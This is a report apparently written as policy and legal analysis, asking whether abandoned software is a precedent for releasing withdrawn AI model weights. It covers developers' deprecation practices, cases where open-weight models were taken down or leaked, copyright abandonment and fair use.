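# Abandonware as a precedent for releasing withdrawn AI model weights

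## What abandonware and withdrawn AI models are

Abandonware is software, most often a computer or video game, that its owner no longer sells or supports. Unlicensed copies of such games circulate widely, and copyright owners often leave them alone. AI developers now discontinue models too, and some users want those models made available for anyone to keep running, as old games are. A post headed *Proposal* on Google's developer forum asked the company to publish its Gemini 2.5 models on the day it shut them down. Users of OpenAI's forum made the same request for Sora 2, and others have campaigned for GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users preferred to its successors.

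### What happens to a discontinued game

Publishers drop programs for ordinary commercial reasons. Savetz (2001), in *Can "Abandonware" Revive Forgotten Programs?*, listed several: the publisher brought out a new version, lost to competitors or went out of business, or the program ran on a machine that had gone out of fashion, such as the Amiga. Sales and support then stop. Savetz described people whose installation disks failed after they had used a program for five years, and who learned that the publisher could not replace the disks.

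Cartridges and discs already sold stay with their owners or are resold second-hand, and people can keep playing them for as long as they and the machines that run them last. The machine is often the problem. HowStuffWorks' *How Abandonware Works* points out that collectors may still have the old cartridges and floppy disks but nothing to run them on. Hobbyists get round this with ROMs and emulators. A ROM is a file holding the contents of a game cartridge or chip, and an emulator is a program that imitates a console or computer so that software written for it runs elsewhere. Once one person has made a ROM, anyone can copy it exactly and at almost no cost, all without the publisher's involvement.

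Merriam-Webster's *abandonware* defines the term commercially, as software "no longer sold or supported by its creator". The entry *"abandonware" meaning in English*, which draws on Wiktionary, is looser and also covers software whose copyright nobody defends any more. The two conditions need separate checking, since a publisher can stop selling a game and still enforce its copyright against people who copy it. From here on, this report uses the word only in its commercial sense, which describes a product's position in the market and has no legal effect.

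Jim Leonard, who helped to build the first network of abandonware websites, agreed. He never liked the term because it is "not a legal concept; it's a dreamer's concept", and he wanted to call the network "oldwarez", after the slang for pirated software. Leonard also distinguished abandonware from public domain games, which many users of the word fail to do. When the owner of Penguin Software declared its old games public domain, they became free for anyone to copy, so he would not call them abandonware.

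The word "abandonware" dates from 1996. Peter Ringering, who ran a website about classic games, is usually credited with coining it late that year. In February 1997 he linked similar sites into the Abandonware Ring, and by October its members had received cease-and-desist letters from a trade association. But the earliest dated quotation in the Wiktionary data is a Usenet post of 12 October 1996 about a program called Wildscan, in a newsgroup for bulletin-board software, so the word may not have started with game collectors. Merriam-Webster's date for the first known use, 2000, is too late.

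### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A large language model consists of a short program and an enormous set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting its training text. When someone types a question, the program combines the text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

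Weights are files that can be copied as exactly as a ROM, but they are much larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, under any licence. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Without these, the weights may be of little use to an archive. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and process.

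People use a hosted model by sending it text through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. The model runs on servers belonging to the developer or one of its partners. Users receive its answers, but the weights never leave those servers.

This difference affects how models can be preserved. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which collects machine-written text for linguists, does not routinely sample open-weight models, because the models themselves can be archived and used to generate text later. Hosted models have to be sampled while the service lasts. The paper missed the original GPT-3 of 2020 and calls it "probably lost forever", though it may be lost only to outsiders, since OpenAI may still have the file.

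### How a developer retires a hosted model

Retiring a model involves an announcement, a notice period and a shutdown. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's shutdown, and the model keeps working until the shutdown date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "deprecated" in the same way and "retired" for models that have been shut down. Older texts can mislead because OpenAI's usage has changed. When vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* compared the two companies, OpenAI was using "deprecated" for models that were no longer available.

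Both companies promise customers of their APIs a minimum period of notice.

| Developer | Kind of model | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image generators | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | Much shorter, "such as 2 weeks" |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | At least 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models sooner where safety or compliance requires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Google publishes the earliest date it might retire a general model and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

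For example, on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would retire the model, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. They had 61 days to test the newer model and change their software. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and requests to it now return a "not found" error. It was the eighth Claude model Anthropic retired that year. Anthropic's notice periods have ranged from 60 days for Claude Haiku 3 to 189 days for Claude Opus 3.

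OpenAI has been less consistent. It promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and it gave that much for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. For GPT-4o, it gave API customers three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and listed no reason. That is half the promised notice, unless OpenAI doesn't count GPT-4o as generally available. A customer complained on its forum within weeks. People who used GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app got only fifteen days' notice, when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February.

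Those two GPT-4o dates are eleven months apart, so a model can be "no longer available" in one place while still offered in another. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms it operates, and Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, sets its own. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its official shutdown. Anyone describing a model as abandoned should first check all of these sources of access.

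Developers retire models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models are roughly proportional to the number it serves. The vale.rocks essay adds other reasons: a model may reproduce copyrighted text, lack proper safeguards or embarrass the company. Because these cases call for different treatment, this report uses two terms. A withdrawn model is any model its developer no longer offers, for whatever reason. A retired model is a withdrawn model that the developer dropped because newer models had superseded it or few people used it, not because of danger or a legal claim. This definition is narrower than Anthropic's use of "retired".

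### Where the copies are

People who have copies of a game can keep them after the publisher discontinues it, but when a developer shuts down a hosted model, the public keeps only the text, images or sound that the model produced. Kim contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, which programmers can keep at an old version indefinitely. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model along with the original, so customers who paid to fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, lose the result too.

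The weights of a withdrawn model may well survive, but in the developer's custody. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

People who share an old game are copying something that thousands of people bought, and they need nothing from the publisher as long as it doesn't object. A hosted model, however, stays unavailable until someone who has the weights publishes them. If that is anyone other than the developer, it is a third-party release, whether or not they have a licence. The third party would first have to get the weights from the developer, with or without its consent.

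Releasing weights is also permanent. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Publishing weights for the first time changes much more than ignoring one more copy of a game already in circulation.

The divide between games and AI has exceptions. If a developer deletes the download page of an open-weight model, people who already downloaded it keep their copies, much as owners of old games keep their cartridges. And some games depend on a publisher's server, so they are closer to hosted models when that server shuts down, a parallel that the vale.rocks essay also draws. Even then, buyers keep the part of the game that ran on their own machines.

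### Four meanings of "precedent"

Someone who calls abandonware a precedent for releasing weights could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the most demanding sense, a precedent is a court ruling that settles the matter. In common-law countries such as the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it. Abandonware would be a binding precedent if a higher court had ruled that people may copy software its owner has abandoned, and if the court's reasoning also applied to model weights.

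In a legal analogy, a lawyer argues that an existing rule for old software should also govern weights because the two are alike in the ways relevant to the rule. A judge does not have to accept the argument, and an opponent would probably first point out that copies of the two are held in different places.

Abandonware could also serve as a model for legislation. A legislature that has allowed libraries to preserve old programs might do something similar for old AI models. The relevant questions are which exceptions lawmakers have granted, on what conditions, and whether those conditions make sense for a file that its owner has never sold. Whether the people who share old games today are breaking the law matters little for this purpose.

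Last, copying old games has become a social custom that seems normal because people do it and many owners do not object. Savetz found in 2001 that some sites would rather ask for forgiveness than permission. This custom gives nobody a right to copy, and an owner can end it with one letter. It may still help a hosting platform or a campaigner guess how a developer would react, provided that AI developers have the same reasons for tolerance as game publishers.

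The sections that follow test abandonware against all four.

### What to ask about a proposal, and in what order

The order matters because an early answer can remove or change later questions. If the weights are already public, the debate is about further copying, not a first release. If the developer wants to publish, most questions about permission no longer apply, but those about harm remain.

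1. How did the developer withdraw the model, why, and who already has a copy of the weights?
2. Does copyright in discontinued software lapse, or does someone still own it?
3. Does an exception for preservation apply? In the United States this includes asking whether anyone would have to bypass an access control, a technical lock on a copyrighted work that the law forbids people to bypass unless an exemption applies.
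4. Which laws protect the weights? Copyright is one candidate. Another is trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.
5. Do owners in fact tolerate copies of this kind, and what leads them to act when they do not?
6. How large is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release would add beyond what existing models and tools already make possible?
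7. What do people lose when the model goes, and could they get it back by some means short of publishing the weights?

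## How the model was withdrawn and who already has a copy

Anyone judging a proposal to release a withdrawn model should find out whether the developer ever published the weights, and why it stopped offering the model. The publication history shows who has a copy and whether they may pass it on. The reason for withdrawal shows whether the developer has merely lost interest, as with most abandoned games, or wants people to stop using the model.

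| What the developer did with the weights | Who has them after the withdrawal | What a third party needs in order to publish them lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| Published them under a licence | Anyone who downloaded them in time | A copy, and compliance with the licence |
| Shared them with selected people, one of whom leaked them | Anyone who copied the leak | The developer's permission, which a leak does not give |
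| Kept them on its own or its partners' servers | The developer and those partners | A copy and permission, both of which have to come from the developer |

### Open-weight models taken down after release

On 15 April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. The team apologised the next day in a statement that Android Authority reproduced. It said it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check of how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarises a report by The Information, adds that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication.

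According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again, and Microsoft declined to comment. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI had no part in making the model, but it then published its own toxicity test results, which gave outsiders a version of the missing check.

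Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was available for much longer before Runway withdrew it. Runway had published it in 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, and a dispute began at once. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face employee julien-c announced that another company, Stability AI, wanted the model taken down as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, named the licence, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI dropped its request, and the model stayed up for almost two years.

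Runway removed this version of Stable Diffusion on 29 August 2024, calling the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", as quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That explanation appears to fit the usual pattern of abandonware, but Runway was also under pressure. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION, an index of images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to child sexual abuse images. Stanford also identified this version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Days before the removal, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public.

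IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the platform. If Runway's explanation is complete, the model was simply retired, but if complaints about child abuse imagery prompted the removal, it was withdrawn because it was dangerous, regardless of its age. The timing makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

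People kept using the model after it was removed. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down, and copies remained available elsewhere. In November 2025, more than a year after the removal, the page of one community copy showed 2.36 million downloads. Another re-uploader calls a copy "archival" and points out that the model dates from 2022 and is several generations behind. Abandonware campaigners make a similar argument about old games, but the complaint that people use the model to make images of child abuse still applies even if the model is outdated.

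Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, part of its VibeVoice family of speech models, under the MIT licence on 25 August 2025. The model turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft removed the code after discovering that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft made the removal sound more temporary, writing that it had "disabled this repo until we are confident" about its use (Microsoft, 2025).

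The takedown was partial. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter version, but no longer lists a larger version, which users have re-uploaded. The programmer brenth82 keeps a copy of the removed code in *ViPodspeak* and says it is meant to preserve the code for the community. By late December 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on software projects, had counted 2,120 forks (copies under other users' accounts) of Microsoft's repository. Some of these may have been made after the removal.

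Microsoft did not abandon VibeVoice but kept developing it, releasing a smaller real-time speech model in December 2025 and a speech recognition model in January 2026. It supplied the real-time model's voices in a form meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Microsoft had a specific objection to one use of the product, and anyone re-uploading the original should expect that it still does.

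Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image model with about four billion weights, under the MIT licence on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). Microsoft later removed it from Hugging Face, and 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* describes users sharing copies and advising one another to back up the code. Microsoft's reason is unclear. It may have found a fault, received a legal complaint or been tidying its pages, so an archivist should ask before assuming it was only tidying.

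Sometimes a platform withdraws models against the wishes of the people who made them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media had shown that people used the site to create nonconsensual pornography. Users organised what they called an archiving effort and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models. Calling a collection an archive is therefore weak evidence that it deserves preserving, and a hosting platform that receives one needs to look at its contents.

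### Why an open licence outlasts a takedown

A licence is the copyright owner's permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying and distributing a work. A developer that deletes its download page stops supplying copies, but people who already have a copy keep the permission that came with it, unless the licence allows the developer to take it back.

The model card of the smallest WizardLM-2 model lists the Apache 2.0 licence, under which each contributor gives recipients a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce and distribute the work. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same two words, as a commenter pointed out in the dispute over that model. The commenter argued that it was pointless to talk of theft because the owners had given the model away.

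The MIT licence permits "any person obtaining a copy" to copy, publish and distribute the work. It sets no end date and reserves no right to revoke the permission. Lawyers have argued over whether an owner can revoke a free permission of this kind, but the lack of such terms would weaken the owner's case, and people who had relied on the licence would have a good defence.

Under both licences, a person who downloads a re-uploaded model receives the original owner's permission, just as the first downloaders did. A re-uploader only has to keep the copyright notice and the licence text with the files and, under Apache 2.0, mark any files they have changed. One person who re-uploaded *Mage-Flow* included the MIT licence on the page, credited Microsoft, stated that the weights were unmodified, and disclaimed any connection with the company.

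So re-uploading a model after a takedown can be lawful without any appeal to abandonware. A later section discusses whether copyright covers weights at all. If it doesn't, re-uploaders face even less risk from copyright, though other laws may still apply.

An open licence can fail if the person who attached it had no right to do so. Microsoft could argue that the WizardLM-2 researchers had no authority to license a model that the safety board had not approved. A re-uploader would answer that the release came from Microsoft's own researchers and that outsiders could not see the company's internal rules. Common-law courts often protect people who rely on appearances, under the doctrine of apparent authority, so the re-uploader probably has the better argument.

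A model may also contain another developer's work. The largest version of WizardLM-2 is a fine-tuned copy of Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral published, so anyone re-uploading it needs permission from both Mistral and Microsoft. Mixtral is also under Apache 2.0, which grants Mistral's permission. If a base model has stricter terms, they still apply to a fine-tuned copy, regardless of the license listed on the copy's page.

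Many models have no clear licence. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 31% of models specified one. Where copyright applies, the public has no general permission to redistribute a model that lacks a licence, even if the developer let everybody download it. An archivist should save the licence text and the model's page with the weights, since a takedown usually removes all three.

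Permission to use a withdrawn model is also useless if nobody has a copy. Choksi and colleagues examined 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face and found that only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. Most models fell out of use quickly. Thousands of people could restore a popular model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but an obscure one may disappear on the day its developer deletes it, even under the most permissive licence.

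A copyright licence does not override other laws, such as those on child abuse imagery, privacy or fraud, and it does not oblige a platform to host the files. A platform may refuse a lawful re-upload because it agrees with the developer's reason for withdrawing the model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from the main platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated people can still find copies. A prominent re-upload removes that barrier. Copies of all these models are already available, but how much harm another copy would do depends on how easy the existing ones are to find.

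### What a restrictive licence changes

A restrictive licence limits who may use a model, for what purpose, or on what terms they may share it. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, a mild example, lets people redistribute Stable Diffusion 1.5 but forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include those restrictions. The licence therefore doesn't permit anyone to publish the model without conditions.

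Meta's licences for its Llama models allow Meta to end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user then has to delete the model. Some terms also exclude particular people. A commenter on the forum page of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* quotes a clause that restricts the rights granted for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and complains that it excludes Europeans. A European archive could not assume that it may hold a model because an American one does.

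Meta has enforced these terms. In May 2026 it sent a legal notice to a software project about modified versions of Llama, and the project removed them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Meta had published the weights for anyone who accepted its conditions, and it could still act against a copy years after the series began. It would have had far fewer grounds to object if the model had been under Apache 2.0.

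Before hosting a withdrawn open-weight model, a platform should check which licence came with the exact version it received. A label such as "open source" is not enough, because developers use it for everything from unrestricted models to ones whose licences exclude whole regions.

### Models that leaked after limited sharing

Sometimes a developer gives the weights to a chosen group under certain conditions, and a member of the group passes them on to outsiders. Copies then circulate as widely as those of a published model, but the public has no licence to use them.

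Meta's four original LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights, are the best-known case. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered them to researchers in universities, governments and non-governmental organisations who applied for access and agreed to use them only for non-commercial purposes. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that someone posted a download link on an anonymous message board a week later. Users then copied the models to other sites.

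Meta responded with takedown notices. In the United States, a copyright owner can send a platform a notice identifying infringing material, and a platform that removes it promptly is generally protected from liability for what its users posted (GitHub, *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*). In a notice dated 20 March 2023, an agent for Meta (2023) described LLaMA as Meta's copyright property and asked GitHub to remove a repository that the agent said hosted the material or helped people download it. The agent added that most copies of the repository infringed to the same extent. GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories, and no court had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

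The notices could not recover the copies already made. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that LLaMA was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They put much of the blame on Meta, which they argued should have known the model would spread given the "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

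Their questions show why it is difficult to call any such event a leak. The more people a developer supplies, and the less it checks them, the more its sharing looks like publication. Such sharing still does not license the model to the public, because the recipients had agreed to specific terms. Meta soon made the dispute over LLaMA less important by publishing later Llama models itself, under the restrictive licences described above.

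Mistral reacted very differently when one of its models leaked. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted files named "miqu-1-70b" on a model-sharing platform. The Decoder reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most community tests. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

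Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that they take up less space and the model runs on cheaper machines. A watermark can help a developer recognise its work or trace a leaked copy. According to VentureBeat, Mensch commented under the files that the poster "might consider attribution". He did not publicly use the watermark or the law to demand their removal, and the files were still online when VentureBeat's article appeared. By then another user had produced an unquantised version.

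Mensch's account suggests why Mistral could be relaxed about the leak. The company had distributed the model "quite openly" to early customers, had finished its main training months before, and had made "good progress since". The leak also brought attention to a young company that wanted a reputation among developers. Both reasons are commercial, and they resemble a game publisher's reasons for ignoring copies of a title it no longer sells.

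Mistral responded with good humour, but it gave nobody a licence. It had built Miqu from Meta's Llama 2, so anyone re-uploading the model might need permission from Meta as well as Mistral. Either company could send a takedown notice at any time to a platform that hosted it.

Reports of leaks need careful reading because "leak" can refer to information about a model or to the model itself. The page where OpenAI introduced its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b includes a sample prompt telling the model that some details about it had leaked onto the internet. The public got the weights from OpenAI, which released them on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0 and a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

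### Hosted models whose weights nobody outside received

Most current campaigns concern hosted models, including GPT-4o. If the developer refuses to publish such a model, a third party can release it only if an outsider steals the weights from the developer or a partner, or an insider hands them over in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Both are likely to involve trade secret law, and theft by hacking is a crime in its own right.

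News of "leaked" hosted models usually concerns unauthorised use rather than copied weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access, reportedly through a contractor's systems, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 companies because of its abilities in cybersecurity. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which in his view made a leak almost inevitable. Nothing in the report of unauthorised access suggests that anyone obtained the weights, and Anthropic can cut off an intruder who only sends requests to its servers.

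Hosted models also disappear for different reasons. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a successor, but it suspended access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, soon after launch, in what Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) calls a "federal suspension". A rule that allowed anyone to publish a model as soon as its developer stopped offering it would have covered both models, and would have treated a government's safety measure as a sign of abandonment.

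A legislator drafting such a rule would need to define withdrawal by its cause and decide who establishes that cause. The developer knows most about it but may leave things out, as Runway's explanation shows. For a retired model, the debate can turn to the benefits, drawbacks and legality of release. For a model withdrawn after misuse or a failed check, the person proposing release should have to show that the problem no longer matters, for instance because someone has since completed a missing test. A temporary suspension does not justify release while the developer still intends to bring the model back.

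### Which of these models resembles a ROM

Members of the public usually already have copies of a discontinued game's ROM but lack the copyright owner's permission to distribute more.

LLaMA and Miqu share both features, so leaked models are the closest match to abandoned games. People who copy them depend on the owner's tolerance, which differed widely between the two companies. The match is imperfect because someone made the ROM from a cartridge the publisher had sold, whereas leaked weights come from a recipient who broke an agreement. A leaked prototype of an unreleased game would be a closer match.

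WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Mage-Flow resemble ROMs only in that the public has copies. People who re-upload these models can usually cite a licence, which people who share ROMs almost never can. Free software that its maker no longer distributes is a better comparison, and it gives anyone who wants to preserve the models a stronger argument.

A hosted model has no copies in circulation and no licence that allows copying, so it is closer to a game that depends on its publisher's server. The largest models are also hard to run at home. A ROM plays on an ordinary computer, but *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes at least 11 specialised processors and more than $300,000 of hardware. Someone who obtained a hosted model of similar size would need similar hardware, or a company willing to run it for them.

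## Whether copyright lapses when software is discontinued

A publisher that stops selling a game still owns the copyright in it. Copyright lasts for a number of years set by law, whether or not the work is still for sale. People who share discontinued games therefore have to argue that the owner gave up the copyright, that their copying is fair use, or that a narrower exception covers them.

### When a 1990 game becomes free to copy

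Employees write most commercial games, and US law treats their employer as the author of these "works made for hire". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, copyright in such a work lasts 95 years from first publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner. The term runs to the end of its last calendar year.

If a company wrote and published a game in 1990, the 95-year term ends on 31 December 2085 and the 120-year term ends in 2110. The earlier date applies, so anyone may copy the game from 1 January 2086, though the original disks are unlikely to last that long. If a programmer working alone wrote the game, copyright lasts for the programmer's lifetime plus 70 years.

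Some older games may already be out of copyright in the US. Until March 1989, US law required a copyright notice on published copies, and a publisher that left it off and did not correct the mistake could lose its copyright. Games first published since then cannot have lost copyright this way.

Other kinds of intellectual property depend on continued use or payment, which may be why people expect copyright to do so. Fagundes and Perzanowski note in *Abandoning Copyright* that US courts may infer that a company has abandoned a trademark after three years without use, and that patents expire early if their owners stop paying fees. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig proposed a similar rule for copyright, under which owners would lose their rights unless they paid one dollar 50 years after publication and again every ten years. Bills to this effect were introduced in 2003 and 2005 but died in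 committee. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, bars countries from imposing such conditions on foreign works.

### What an owner must do to abandon a copyright

US courts let an owner give up a copyright before it expires. The owner must intend to surrender the right and show that intention by an overt act. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.24 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Abandonment* treats abandonment as a defence, so the person who copied the work has to prove it.

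Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of the test for abandonment in *National Comics Publications, Inc. v. Fawcett Publications, Inc.* (1951). Fawcett had copied Superman comics for its own hero, Captain Marvel. The trial judge excused the copying because a newspaper syndicate had published many Superman strips with a faulty copyright notice or none. Hand disagreed, because an owner abandons a copyright only by an overt act showing that it means to surrender its rights "and to allow the public to copy" the work. The syndicate had kept trying to print notices, which proved that it wanted to keep its rights. It might still have lost the copyright in particular strips through carelessness, but Hand called that "forfeiture", which can happen to an owner who never meant to give up its rights. By the same reasoning, a copyright notice on a game's title screen is evidence against abandonment.

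Copyright does not lapse just because the owner stops supplying copies. In *Dodd, Mead & Co., Inc. v. Lilienthal* (S.D.N.Y. 1981), a publisher told an author it would print no more of his book until he paid a debt. The author had copies printed elsewhere and argued that the publisher had abandoned its rights. The judge ruled that "mere inaction" is not abandonment. The case is a weak test of what happens when a product leaves the market, because the publisher had in fact printed another 2,000 copies. The contract is more informative. It returned the rights to the author if the book stayed out of print for six months and the publisher then failed to reprint it within six months of a written request. Authors need such clauses because a publisher keeps its rights when a book goes out of print, and the clauses return those rights to the author, not the public.

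Abandonment defences usually fail. Fagundes and Perzanowski collected 293 US decisions, 131 of which concerned only forfeiture. In the other 162, courts found abandonment 17 times. Fagundes and Perzanowski consider "it went out of print" an implausible defence.

A few judges have been more willing to find abandonment. In 1938 an appeals court did so partly because a publisher had discontinued its magazine, though the Supreme Court later reversed the decision on another question. In 1983 a federal judge in Georgia also found abandonment in the case of a television station that routinely destroyed tapes of its news broadcasts. Fagundes and Perzanowski reject both rulings and suggest that the station may simply have lacked space for the tapes. An abandonware site could cite these cases but would probably lose.

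Copyright owners can abandon their rights more reliably with a written statement. Two authors who wanted to import copies of their book from Hong Kong signed a document headed "Abandonment of Copyright", and a California court accepted it. US law at the time restricted imports of copyrighted books printed abroad, and in 1984 Hewlett-Packard gave up its copyrights in 246 works, including owner's manuals. After the restriction ended, filings to abandon copyright fell to about 12 works a year, so an archivist is unlikely to find a particular game among them.

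Looser statements have produced inconsistent results. One court found abandonment where a software company had distributed a program with a notice that there were "currently" no restrictions on it, even though the word suggests that restrictions might return. Another court found it insufficient that the maker of a meditation video had written that he had "never cared about the copyrights". The speaker must also own the copyright. The game designer Tim Schafer once told players of old games to "go ahead—steal this game", but a designer cannot give away rights that belong to a publisher.

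A copyright owner may be able to give up some rights and keep others. FormGen, which owned the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D*, encouraged players to build new levels and share them free of charge. Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD. In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998), Judge Alex Kozinski thought FormGen might have abandoned its exclusive right to create and give away levels, but had never abandoned the right to sell them. A New York court refused to recognise partial abandonment in a dispute over *Star Trek*. Fagundes and Perzanowski found only one decision, from 1888, in which partial abandonment determined the outcome.

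The same test produces very different results for physical property. If someone leaves a couch on the kerb with a sign reading "free", they have abandoned it, and whoever takes it becomes its owner. Its position is good evidence of the owner's wishes, because few people leave furniture outside if they mean to keep it. A publisher that clears out its last boxes of a game gives up only copies, and US law treats owning a copy as separate from owning the copyright. A couch also takes up room, while a copyright costs nothing to keep, so neglecting a copyright is much weaker evidence that its owner wants to give it up. Fagundes and Perzanowski argue that judges should demand clear evidence of abandonment, partly because an abandoned copyright passes to everyone permanently.

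An owner that tolerates copying may still give some people a defence. If a publisher emails a site to say it doesn't mind the copying, the site may have an implied licence, or the publisher may have waived its rights against that site. Either defence protects only the people the publisher dealt with, and an owner can usually revoke an implied licence.

Other countries differ on whether an owner can abandon copyright. German courts have rejected abandonment altogether, and in the United Kingdom a statement giving up copyright may only be a licence that the owner can withdraw. India and Kenya recognise abandonment. An archive that works across borders should ask for an express, irrevocable licence instead of relying on a declaration of abandonment.

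### Fair use of a game nobody sells

Fair use is a US defence for copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. Judges decide each case on its facts by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market. But one recent decision is closely relevant to any website that offers complete copies of old games.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, scanned printed books and lent the scans online. It normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries held on paper, a system known as controlled digital lending. Four publishers sued over 127 books. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers on all four fair use factors.

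Courts judge the purpose of a use mainly by whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end. The Second Circuit accepted that the archive's lending was non-commercial but still held that its purpose weighed against fair use, because people read the scans just as they would the originals. People who download a 1990 game to play it are likewise using it as its publisher intended. A historian who copies the game to study its code, or a critic who shows parts of it in a video, has a better argument.

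The nature of the work also counts against the website, though this factor seldom decides a case. Courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones, and Kozinski called the aliens and radioactive slime of Duke Nukem's world "clearly fantasies".

An abandonware site copies the whole game. Courts have allowed complete copying where a different purpose required it, as when Google scanned entire books to build a search tool that showed readers only snippets. In that case, the Second Circuit considered how much of each book the public could see, and an abandonware site makes the entire game available.

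The website's best argument is on market effect, since a publisher that sells no copies seems to have no sales to lose. But courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and they count markets for new versions. Kozinski wrote that only FormGen could enter the market for new *Duke Nukem* stories, and "whether it chooses to do so is entirely its business". Old games do return to sale, and since 2008 the online shop GOG has sought out the owners of classic games to sell them again.

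The defendant also has to prove that its copying does no harm. The Internet Archive failed to persuade the court of this with evidence from the pandemic, when it briefly let up to 10,000 people borrow each scan at once. Its expert found that library loans of the publishers' e-books fell after this ended, though they should have risen if the scans had been taking readers away.

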